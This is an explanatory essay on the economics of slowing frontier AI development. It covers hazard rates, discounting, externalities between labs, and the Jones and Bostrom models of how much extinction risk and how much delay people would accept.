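# Would AI developers accept slower development in exchange for lower extinction risk?

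## What does a developer give up, and gain, by slowing down?

Frontier labs develop the most capable general AI models; the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some of the people who run them think AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that poorly managed AI could pose "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

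The same companies have been building the technology about as fast as they can. OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Three days later, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

Either the people in charge accept the risk to get the benefits sooner, or something stops them from acting on what they prefer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate (Bloomberg News, cited in Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*). The labs have also publicly called for a slower pace, but a company content to race would lose little by saying the same.

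### What the time is for, and what it costs

Racing means developing as fast as one can. Pacing means deliberately slowing down, without stopping, so that safety work can catch up. The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* quotes Altman as saying that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

A developer that slows down gains time, and the value of that time depends on what people do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of that period could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about systems that can. He now thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. This is a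 judgement, and much of the case for slowing down depends on it. Slowing down also gives people outside the labs time they need to test models and debate what rules they want.

A company that slows down collects its revenue later. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, so disappointing investors would be expensive. A slower lab may also lose its lead, and it is hard to tell whether that would help or harm safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company has more influence than a follower in getting rivals to adopt better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

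Slower development would make everyone else wait longer for growth and medicine. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about five million a month. Only some of those deaths would be due to a month's delay, namely the ones that AI-driven medicine would have prevented had it come a month earlier. Nobody knows how many that is, and new treatments still have to get through trials and into clinics, however quickly a model designs them.

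Bostrom expects that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases if it did what people wanted, so delaying it also leaves humanity exposed to these dangers for longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that a later arrival gives society more time to handle the other upheavals that advanced AI brings, but also makes it more likely that authoritarian countries control more of the future.

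### Hazard, and the sum behind a probability

In a CNN interview, Amodei declined to put a single number on the risk because a fixed percentage makes it sound like "a roll of the dice", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He said the chance of disaster is very low on the right path and could exceed existing estimates on the wrong one. This is a useful way to think about speed, because the decision depends on how much slowing down would reduce the risk. Two people can agree on that reduction even if they disagree wildly about how high the risk is.

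The hazard is the rate, per month or year, at which the catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan takes a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is 1 minus e to the power of minus 0.12, or about 11 percent. It is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard matters only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The gap widens as the cumulative hazard rises. A cumulative hazard of 1 gives a probability of 63 percent, and 2 gives 86 percent.

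The same calculation can also convert a total probability into a monthly hazard. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent within a decade" implies a cumulative hazard above 0.105, or an average of at least about 0.088 percent a month. His figure covers only extinction. Gan counts any catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, but only during the period between AI automating machine learning engineering (the work of building AI models) and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. Two such estimates may differ simply because they cover different events over different periods.

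Gan divides the hazard into two kinds. State hazard comes from running a model at its current level of capability, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, whose properties are still unknown, and it builds up with each gain in capability. A developer that slows down must still make the same gains to reach a given capability, and it spends more months exposed to state hazard along the way. Slowing down therefore makes it safer only if it uses the extra time to study the risks of stronger models before training them.

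### When delay lowers the risk

Delay therefore lowers extinction risk only if it produces enough safety knowledge to outweigh the longer exposure. Suppose a cumulative hazard of 0.12 lies ahead, and a month of waiting, with today's models in use, adds 0.002. If the month's safety research removes 5 percent of the hazard ahead, or 0.006, the wait lowers the total by 0.004. If the research removes only 1 percent, or 0.0012, the wait raises the total by 0.0008. Without any safety learning, every month of waiting raises the total.

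A lab that stops training stronger models can still learn by studying the ones it has. But it might use the chips freed from training to serve customers instead of doing safety research. Computing power also keeps growing during a slowdown, so the lab has more chips when it speeds up again and makes up part of the lost time. The final delay is therefore shorter than the cut in research suggests.

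Even if a delay teaches nobody anything, it may postpone the catastrophe and so give people alive today more years of life. Someone could reasonably want that, although it does not make the catastrophe less likely.

Delay can also fail if other developers don't wait. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) contains the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. In it, Anthropic warns that if one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applies the same reasoning to countries, saying that America cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

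This argument requires the rival to become more dangerous than it would have been if the other lab had kept going. Suppose two labs each add 0.5 percent a month to the hazard. If one stops and the other continues exactly as before, the total halves. The total rises only if the remaining lab's hazard more than doubles. That could happen if it takes over the stopped lab's customers and staff and speeds up, or if it never gets the safety methods the stopped lab would have found and shared. How likely this is depends on how far behind the rival is and how much less careful it is. A lab with a six-month lead can slow down somewhat before anyone overtakes it. Any lab that thinks of itself as the careful one can use the argument, which is a reason to ask for evidence each time. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation had not yet arisen, though it looked likely enough to prepare for.

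### The hurdle

Even when delay lowers the risk of catastrophe, the reduction may be too small to justify waiting. A decision-maker's hurdle is the smallest reduction in that risk for which they would accept one more month or year of delay.

The simplest hurdle comes from discounting, which means valuing later benefits less than earlier ones. If 97 dollars today is as good to you as 100 dollars in a year, your discount rate is about 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month. An owner with that rate loses about 0.25 percent of the value of a company's future for each month of delay, so if nothing else counts, the owner's hurdle is 0.25 percent a month. In the example above, a month of productive waiting lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.004, which raises the chance of having a future to enjoy by about 0.4 percent in relative terms. This gain is larger than the 0.25 percent loss, so the owner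 should accept the delay.

People discount future benefits partly because money they have now can earn interest in the meantime. Pure time preference is the part of discounting that is due to caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. People who put off the dentist, knowing that the tooth will hurt more next month, show some pure time preference.

For an individual, the larger drawback of waiting is often the chance of dying before the benefits arrive. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. If she waits, a more skilful surgeon may become available, but the disease may kill her first. A patient with a 10 percent chance of dying this year needs a much bigger improvement in the odds of surgery to justify waiting than one whose chance is 1 in 1,000. Similarly, an old person who thinks only of her own lifespan needs a larger safety gain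 to justify delay than her granddaughter does. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that people who decide by their own survival may take gambles that humanity as a whole should refuse.

How much money affects the hurdle depends on risk aversion, which economists write as gamma and which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With a gamma of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of income is worth the same, so a rise from 20,000 to 40,000 dollars a year is worth as much as a rise from 40,000 to 80,000. With a gamma of 2, the second rise is worth half as much as the first. People with a high gamma gain little from becoming ten times richer and lose a great deal if they die, so their hurdle is low. This argument is weaker where the benefit of AI is extra years of healthy life, because extra years do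 not lose value as fast as extra purchases do.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare money with the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $5 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $5 million. This figure describes small risks to separate people, so applying it to extinction assumes that it still holds when the risk is large and everyone shares it.

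A society weighing slower development has to decide whose interests to count. A town considering a flood wall built to last two hundred years faces the same choice. On a person-affecting view, the town counts only people who exist now, so for most of its life the wall would protect nobody the town counts. On an impersonal view, it also counts the people who would live there later. The numbers are far larger for extinction, because everyone who might ever live is at stake. An impersonal view therefore makes even a small reduction in the risk worth a long wait, while a person-affecting view gives more weight to the patients who die during the delay.

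A company's hurdle also comes from an externality, which is a harm that one party's choice imposes on others. A driver who speeds down a residential street saves himself two minutes, but the danger falls partly on the people on the pavement. The hazard externality is the part of the risk from one lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab does not count.

Suppose there are three equal labs. If all of them wait a month, the cumulative hazard falls by 0.4 percent, as before; if only one waits, it falls by a third of that, about 0.13 percent. Deciding together, the three accept the delay because they give up 0.25 percent of their value for a 0.4 percent reduction in hazard. A lab that decides alone gives up the same 0.25 percent of its own value for a 0.13 percent reduction and refuses, because it ignores the protection that its waiting gives the other two. Gan measures every hurdle by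 how much the hazard would fall if all the labs waited a month. On that scale, the lone lab's hurdle is 0.75 percent, three times the industry's.

Rivalry further increases a developer's gain from speed. A month's head start may bring in customers who would otherwise have gone to another lab. The labs as a group do not profit from this part of the gain, because it only moves customers from one lab to another.

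The labs' joint interest also differs from society's. Their joint profit leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, as well as every loss to people who own no part of the companies. Society's hurdle could still be higher or lower than the labs', because society has more lives to lose in a catastrophe but also more patients waiting for a cure.

*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Altman as saying that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, which, taken literally, would mean that no benefit could justify any such risk. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* quotes milder words from the same meeting: the industry "must not accept too much technological risk" for the sake of the benefits. That wording allows some risk, and a company that trains a stronger model while the risk is above zero has in practice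 accepted some.

### What people say and what they do

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices seem to show. Behaviour is usually better evidence of what people want than talk, which is unreliable because people give up nothing by answering. For example, someone who orders chips every day probably likes them, even if they praise salad.

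Behaviour is worse evidence of what people prefer when each person's best choice depends on what the others do. At a concert, once the front rows stand up, everyone behind them has to stand to see the stage. Judging by behaviour alone, an observer would conclude that the audience likes standing, when most of them might prefer that everybody sat down. Similarly, a frontier lab's speed may show how much the people in charge value developing advanced AI early, or only what they do when they expect their rivals to keep moving fast. To tell which, one would have to know what speed limit they would choose if it bound every lab at once.

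## How much extinction risk would people accept for faster growth and longer lives?

Suppose one decision-maker sets the speed of AI development for everyone, so that rivalry plays no part. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, made rough calculations of how much extinction risk the benefits are worth and was surprised by the results, according to SIEPR's *What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise*. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) uses a small model in which society can run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone, and has to decide when to stop.

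### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's model, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year while the AI runs, compared with an American average of 2 percent over the past 150 years. Each year also carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI before switching it off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at once. If society survives, consumption stays at the higher level forever.

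If consumption grows at rate g and the extinction hazard is δ, then after T years consumption has multiplied by e^(gT) and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. Society wants to maximize e^(−δT) × u(c). Population size and the discount rate scale the gains and losses equally, so neither affects the answer.

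Now consider running the AI for one more year. The cost is a chance δ of losing u(c). The benefit is that consumption rises by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one extra unit of consumption. Society should continue while the benefit is larger and stop when the two are equal, at δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

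u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is growth divided by risk, which here is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10.

Jones bases the initial value of a year of life on the value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old American's life is worth $10 million and she has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, about six times average annual consumption of $40,000. At that value, one more year of AI raises consumption in every future year by 10 percent, but it also carries a 1 percent chance of losing those years, an expected loss equal to 6 percent of consumption in each. The gain is larger, so society should continue. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop once it is worth ten times their annual consumption.

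How soon that happens depends on gamma. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the multiple by which consumption has grown. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.4, and the probability of extinction is 33 percent.

With a gamma of 2, the value of a year of life is 7 times the consumption multiple, minus 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of 11/7, or 1.57, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4.4 percent risk. With a gamma of 3, society stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2.4 percent. These results agree with the tables in the working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which round the two risks to 4 and 2 percent.

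If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, growth divided by risk is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on at any of these values of gamma. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", and small changes to them greatly affect the result. With logarithmic utility and a risk of 1.5 percent a year, the same formula implies that society should run the AI for just under seven years, at a total risk of about 9.5 percent.

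A safer AI can lead society to accept more total risk, because society runs it for longer. If the extinction risk is 0.5 percent a year, logarithmic utility implies running the AI for 140 years, with a 50 percent chance of extinction over that period. Any survivors would then be more than a million times richer. Nobody knows how well-being changes at such incomes, so I would not put much weight on the large risks that logarithmic utility allows.

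### Why extra wealth buys so little risk

With a gamma of 2, well-being in Jones's units is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. A 57 percent rise in consumption takes it to 6.36, and a 55-fold rise takes it only to 6.98. If this society ran the AI for 40 years, it would have a 67 percent chance of surviving with a well-being of 6.98. Counting extinction as zero, that is an average of 4.7, well below the 6 it started with. With logarithmic utility, the same 55-fold rise takes well-being from 6 to 10, and a 67 percent chance of 10 averages 6.7, which is better than a certain 6.

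Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) reports an objection to the ceiling from the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines and machines that no king could have bought a thousand years ago. If new products keep raising the ceiling on how good a life money can buy, growth is worth more than it would be if the ceiling were fixed.

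People's willingness to gamble also depends on how much they already have. With a gamma of 2, an American whose consumption is half the average values a year of life at 2.5 times her annual consumption and would start the AI at any risk below 4 percent a year. Someone whose consumption is twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption and would refuse any risk above about 0.8 percent a year. By this reasoning, rich people should be the most cautious about gambling on growth.

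A planner choosing for everyone has to pick one stopping date, although the poor would want a later date than the rich. *Modifying Jones’ AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that adapts the model, also assumes that society can decide collectively, which its author calls "a big if". The model shows how much risk would be worth taking for people with given preferences, but it does not predict what several competing labs would do.

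### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, AI can also improve medicine. Society chooses once whether to adopt AI or never have it, and adoption carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10 percent, or consumption becomes infinite at once (a "singularity"). The death rate either stays at 1 percent or halves, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which Jones finds adoption worthwhile.

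| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

People with a gamma of 2 or 3 would accept only a small extinction risk even for infinite wealth, but they would accept a risk of more than one in four to halve the death rate.

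As gamma rises, the acceptable risk falls towards 25 percent but not below it, because longer life and extinction both change how many years people live. In this model, the value of the future shrinks by 2 percent for each year that people look ahead: 1 percent because they may die first and 1 percent for other discounting, net of births. At that rate, a stream of future years is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of life now. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5 percent and raises the value to about 67 years. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth about 50, so even someone who gets nothing from extra consumption would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction in exchange for longer life.

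Each increase in consumption is worth less than the last because people add it to what they already have that year. An extra year of life comes with its own meals, friends and work, so in Jones's model it is worth as much as any earlier year, apart from discounting. Someone who thinks eighty good years are enough would accept less risk than Jones's figures suggest. The model also gives everyone the same chance of dying at every age, though a halved death rate is worth far more over the next decade to an 80-year-old than to a 20-year-old.

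Jones then puts more weight on the future by lowering the discount rate. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, the acceptable risk for a gamma of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Much of this increase comes from population growth, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and an impersonal view counts all the extra people. If instead the same number of people are born each year and only their lifespans double, Jones finds an acceptable risk of 50 percent without discounting.

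*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that a risk of extinction works like a discount rate, because it makes humanity less likely to reach later years. People who expect humanity to die out soon anyway therefore have less future to protect, which can weaken their incentive to prevent any one cause of extinction.

All these figures rest on a value of life taken from small risks, and nobody has observed what people would demand for accepting a one-in-four chance of death. A higher value of life would weaken the case for risking extinction for faster growth, but would barely change the case for risking it for longer lives. If a year of life is worth 12 years of consumption instead of 6, then with a gamma of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 4.9 to about 2.6 percent for growth alone, but only from 29 to 27 percent with the death rate halved.

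The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than his table shows.

### Paying with money

People can also spend money on safety without delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average GDP per person of $85,000.

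In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. The risk is 1 percent if they spend nothing on safety, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Society should keep spending until the last dollar reduces well-being today by as much as it adds by improving the chance of survival. With a gamma of 2 and no concern for future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

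He then runs 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the best share of GDP to spend is 8.1 percent. If people care about one future generation as large as the present one, the average rises to 18.4 percent.

In a third of the main simulations, the best choice is to spend nothing on reducing the risk, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Even the first dollar then buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's main example, spending nothing would be best if the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

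The large spending shares are inconsistent with the paper's own value of life, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the equation measures spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of consumption. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the main example buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best choice is to spend nothing. The simulations use the same equation, so their 8 percent average is doubtful too.

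On the same assumptions, some spending to reduce the risk becomes worthwhile once the starting risk is above about 2.5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those levels, spending several percent of GDP a year could be justified even for people who care only about themselves.

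A lab deciding alone would spend less than this because of the hazard externality. Jones writes that the labs' actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Paying with delay

Spending money on safety need not delay AI. People consume less for a while but still get the cures and the growth on time. Slower development makes them wait for those benefits, and the better AI turns out to be, the more they lose by waiting. The burden also falls on different people. A government can tax the rich more heavily than the poor, but it cannot shift the harm of a late cure away from the patients who need it. Knowing that someone would pay $100,000 for a 1 percent reduction in risk is therefore not enough to work out how many months they would wait.

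Doing more safety research also slows AI development when the two need the same resources. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge builds up and lowers the hazard, but producing it takes computing power that a lab could otherwise use to develop more advanced AI.

Jones's 25 percent figure is the risk worth taking to have AI instead of never having it. Most proposals for slowing down would only make AI arrive later, so the figure does not imply a willingness to rush. Jones does not calculate how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile, but his second model can be used to do so. Suppose gamma is 2, AI would bring 10 percent growth and halve the death rate, and the risk of adopting it today is 10 percent. Society should adopt it today if the alternative is never having it. But if society can wait a year, with ordinary growth and mortality in the meantime,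 it should do so if waiting lowers the risk to about 9.5 percent or less.

Such a small reduction in risk would justify a year's delay because most people would survive the year and still get the benefits afterwards. If AI brings growth but no medical progress, the reduction needed is even smaller, at about 0.16 percentage points from a starting risk of 2 percent.

This calculation assumes the year of waiting is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) objects that much of the research on this trade-off also assumes that stagnation is safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, new technology may help control them, and richer societies may be willing to spend more on safety. Some technological growth can then lower the total risk, and stopping entirely may raise it.

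Houlden makes two changes to Jones's first model that matter for delay. The first lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off, so running the AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10. In the nearly logarithmic case, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15, and with a gamma of 2 it is no longer worth starting the AI. The change matters less if AI brings 30 percent growth.

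Second, he allows society to pause before it starts the AI and use the time to make it safer. In his example, AI would bring 30 percent growth at a risk of 1 percent a year, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He finds that the pause is worthwhile only if gamma is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. When it isn't worthwhile, it lowers that value by around 0.4 percent.

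Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming that each year of waiting lowers the annual risk by 10 or 20 percent. In some cases, the best pause was five years, which cut the annual risk to 0.6 percent, or thirteen years, which cut it to 0.27 percent. In many other cases, he originally found that society should not pause at all.

Some of those zeros were wrong, which made pausing look less attractive than Houlden's assumptions implied. In August 2025, he added a correction explaining that his code had found local instead of global optima, meaning it settled on the best answer near its starting point and missed better ones further away. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases where the original table had none.

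The corrected results still depend on how quickly a pause makes AI safer, and Houlden chose those rates for illustration.

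## How long would people wait for a safer system?

A patient who would rather have a risky operation than none may still do better to have it next year. In the working paper that compares humanity to a heart patient, Bostrom calculates how long such a wait should last. He takes a person-affecting view and defines a catastrophe as everyone dying as soon as someone launches a superintelligence.

### Launch now or never

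Bostrom first considers a choice in which waiting is not an option. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

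If the probability of catastrophe is x, launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. The two are equal when x is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

This means only that a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years comes to about 40 years on average. It doesn't make a 97 percent risk acceptable, and someone who prefers the 40 ordinary years isn't making a mathematical error. The figure also has no bearing on when to launch. If a year of safety work could lower the risk from 97 to 90 percent, waiting would raise everyone's chance of surviving the launch from 3 to 10 percent.

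The break-even risk depends heavily on how many years the medicine adds. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. If it doubled the years people have left, the risk would be 50 percent, the same as Jones's result for doubled lifespans without discounting.

### The timing rule

Now suppose people can wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and p the probability that launching today causes a catastrophe. If the system launches today, a person can expect to live another (1 − p)/m₁ years.

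If she waits a year instead, she gets a year of ordinary life first. With probability m₀ she dies during that year and loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years she could have expected from a launch. If safety work lowers the catastrophe probability by d in the meantime, her expected lifespan rises by d/m₁. Ignoring the small chance that she dies before she can use the better odds, waiting is worthwhile if

1 + d/m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁

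Multiplying by m₁ and rearranging gives the timing rule:

d > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The right side is the smallest yearly drop in risk that would justify her waiting. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent (1/40) and m₁ at 0.07 percent. With a 20 percent risk, the required drop is 2.5 × 0.8 − 0.07, or about 1.9 percentage points a year. She should therefore wait another year if it would bring the risk down from 20 percent to about 18.1 percent or less.

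At a 50 percent risk, the hurdle is only 1.2 points, because the people who die while waiting had just an even chance of benefiting. If life after launch is already very long, making it longer barely changes the hurdle. At a 20 percent risk, the hurdle would rise only from 1.9 to 2 points if successful medicine abolished death, but it would fall to 0.3 points if success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400.

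The 2.5 percent annual death rate is about three times the actual one. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of a world population of roughly 8 billion. The rates differ because most people die old. A constant 2.5 percent a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it assumes the same risk of death every year. A 30-year-old is actually very unlikely to die this year, and most people now alive will die decades from now.

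For a delay of about a year, the actual death rate is more accurate. Using it lowers the risk reduction needed to justify the delay, at a 20 percent extinction risk, from 1.9 to about 0.6 percentage points. For a delay of several decades, 2.5 percent a year is more accurate, because the people now alive will grow old.

### Months, years or decades

To find the best length of delay, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. At 10 percent a year, a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent and then to 16.2 percent. The yearly fall shrinks along with the risk, so at some point it drops below the hurdle, and people should then launch. This happens when the risk reaches

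(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate (0.105 for 10 percent a year). The table gives some of his results, with the starting risk along the top.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
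| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 1 percent of it a year, waiting the first year lowers the risk by half a point. That is less than the 1.2-point hurdle, so waiting loses more life than it saves. If safety work removes 90 percent a year, the risk falls from 50 percent to 1 percent in 20 months, and waiting longer gains little. The longest waits come at rates in between, where each year lowers the risk enough to justify waiting but the work takes many years.

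When safety progress is slow, the best time to launch can still carry a high risk. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, launching immediately is best at any risk below 69 percent. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of almost nine years, which lowers the risk to 32 percent. If safety work achieves nothing, his results favour launching immediately even at a 95 percent risk, but never launching at 99 percent. His table also seems to contain an error, because it gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year, while his formula gives about 31.

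The short waits also depend on the death rate. With a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best wait is eight months at his 2.5 percent death rate and almost eleven years at 0.8 percent. Eleven years overestimates the best wait, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but the correct figure is still several years. The preference for very short delays therefore comes partly from assuming that everyone is equally likely to die next year.

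### How impatience can work both ways

The calculations so far count a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, but dying in the launch still deprives people of the years they value most. Discounting therefore lengthens the wait if life after AI is longer but no better than life now. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

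If life after AI is also twice as good, the best wait at the same discount rate is 6.7 years. With the same improvement but no discounting, his formula gives 9.2 years, so better quality alone would barely change the answer. Most of the reduction comes from discounting, because someone who discounts the future wants the better life to start soon.

Discounting the future shortens the wait when the chance of success multiplied by the improvement in quality of life is greater than 1. If people wait, they get a year of ordinary life, worth 1. If they launch at a 20 percent risk, they have an 80 percent chance of a year worth 2, or 1.6 on average. An impatient person gives extra weight to the coming year, so she leans towards launching. If the better life were worth only 1.1, the average would be 0.88, and she would lean towards waiting. She would also lean towards waiting at an 80 percent risk,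 where even a life twice as good averages only 0.4.

Bostrom's highest discount rate is 5 percent a year. *The Paradox of Doom* cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average adult discounted the future by about 33 percent a year, though estimates varied greatly with the context. With a 33 percent discount rate and a 20 percent risk, the hurdle would be about 12 percentage points a year if life after AI were twice as good. If life were no better, a person would wait even if the delay brought no safety gain, because she would care too little about the distant centuries to risk the next few years. These experiments mostly don't isolate pure time preference, so 33 percent is probably too high for this purpose, but the example shows that impatient people don't necessarily want AI sooner.

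### When extra years lose value

The timing rule treats 1,400 years of life as worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that people value life this way, because few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He therefore adds risk aversion over years of life, with a gamma of 0.26 taken from research on health choices. Jones's gamma is a different quantity that applies to consumption.

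With a gamma of 0.26, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. The coin flip becomes a bad bet, but the break-even risk in the launch-or-never choice falls only from 97 to 93 percent. This gamma affects timing more. When life after AI is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 percent, the wait rises from zero to 1.1 years for a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, and from zero to 4.4 years for a 50 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year.

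The value of gamma comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether it applies to lifespans of centuries. If the choice were between launching the system and never launching it, someone who sees no value in living more than another 80 years would accept at most a 50 percent risk, however long the medicine could keep her alive.

### Old and young

Individuals can differ widely from the average. For example, an 80-year-old might have a 5 percent chance of dying this year, while a 20-year-old's chance is 0.07 percent. Both would face a 20 percent risk if the system launched now, and safety work would cut that risk by a tenth each year, or by 2 percentage points in the first year.

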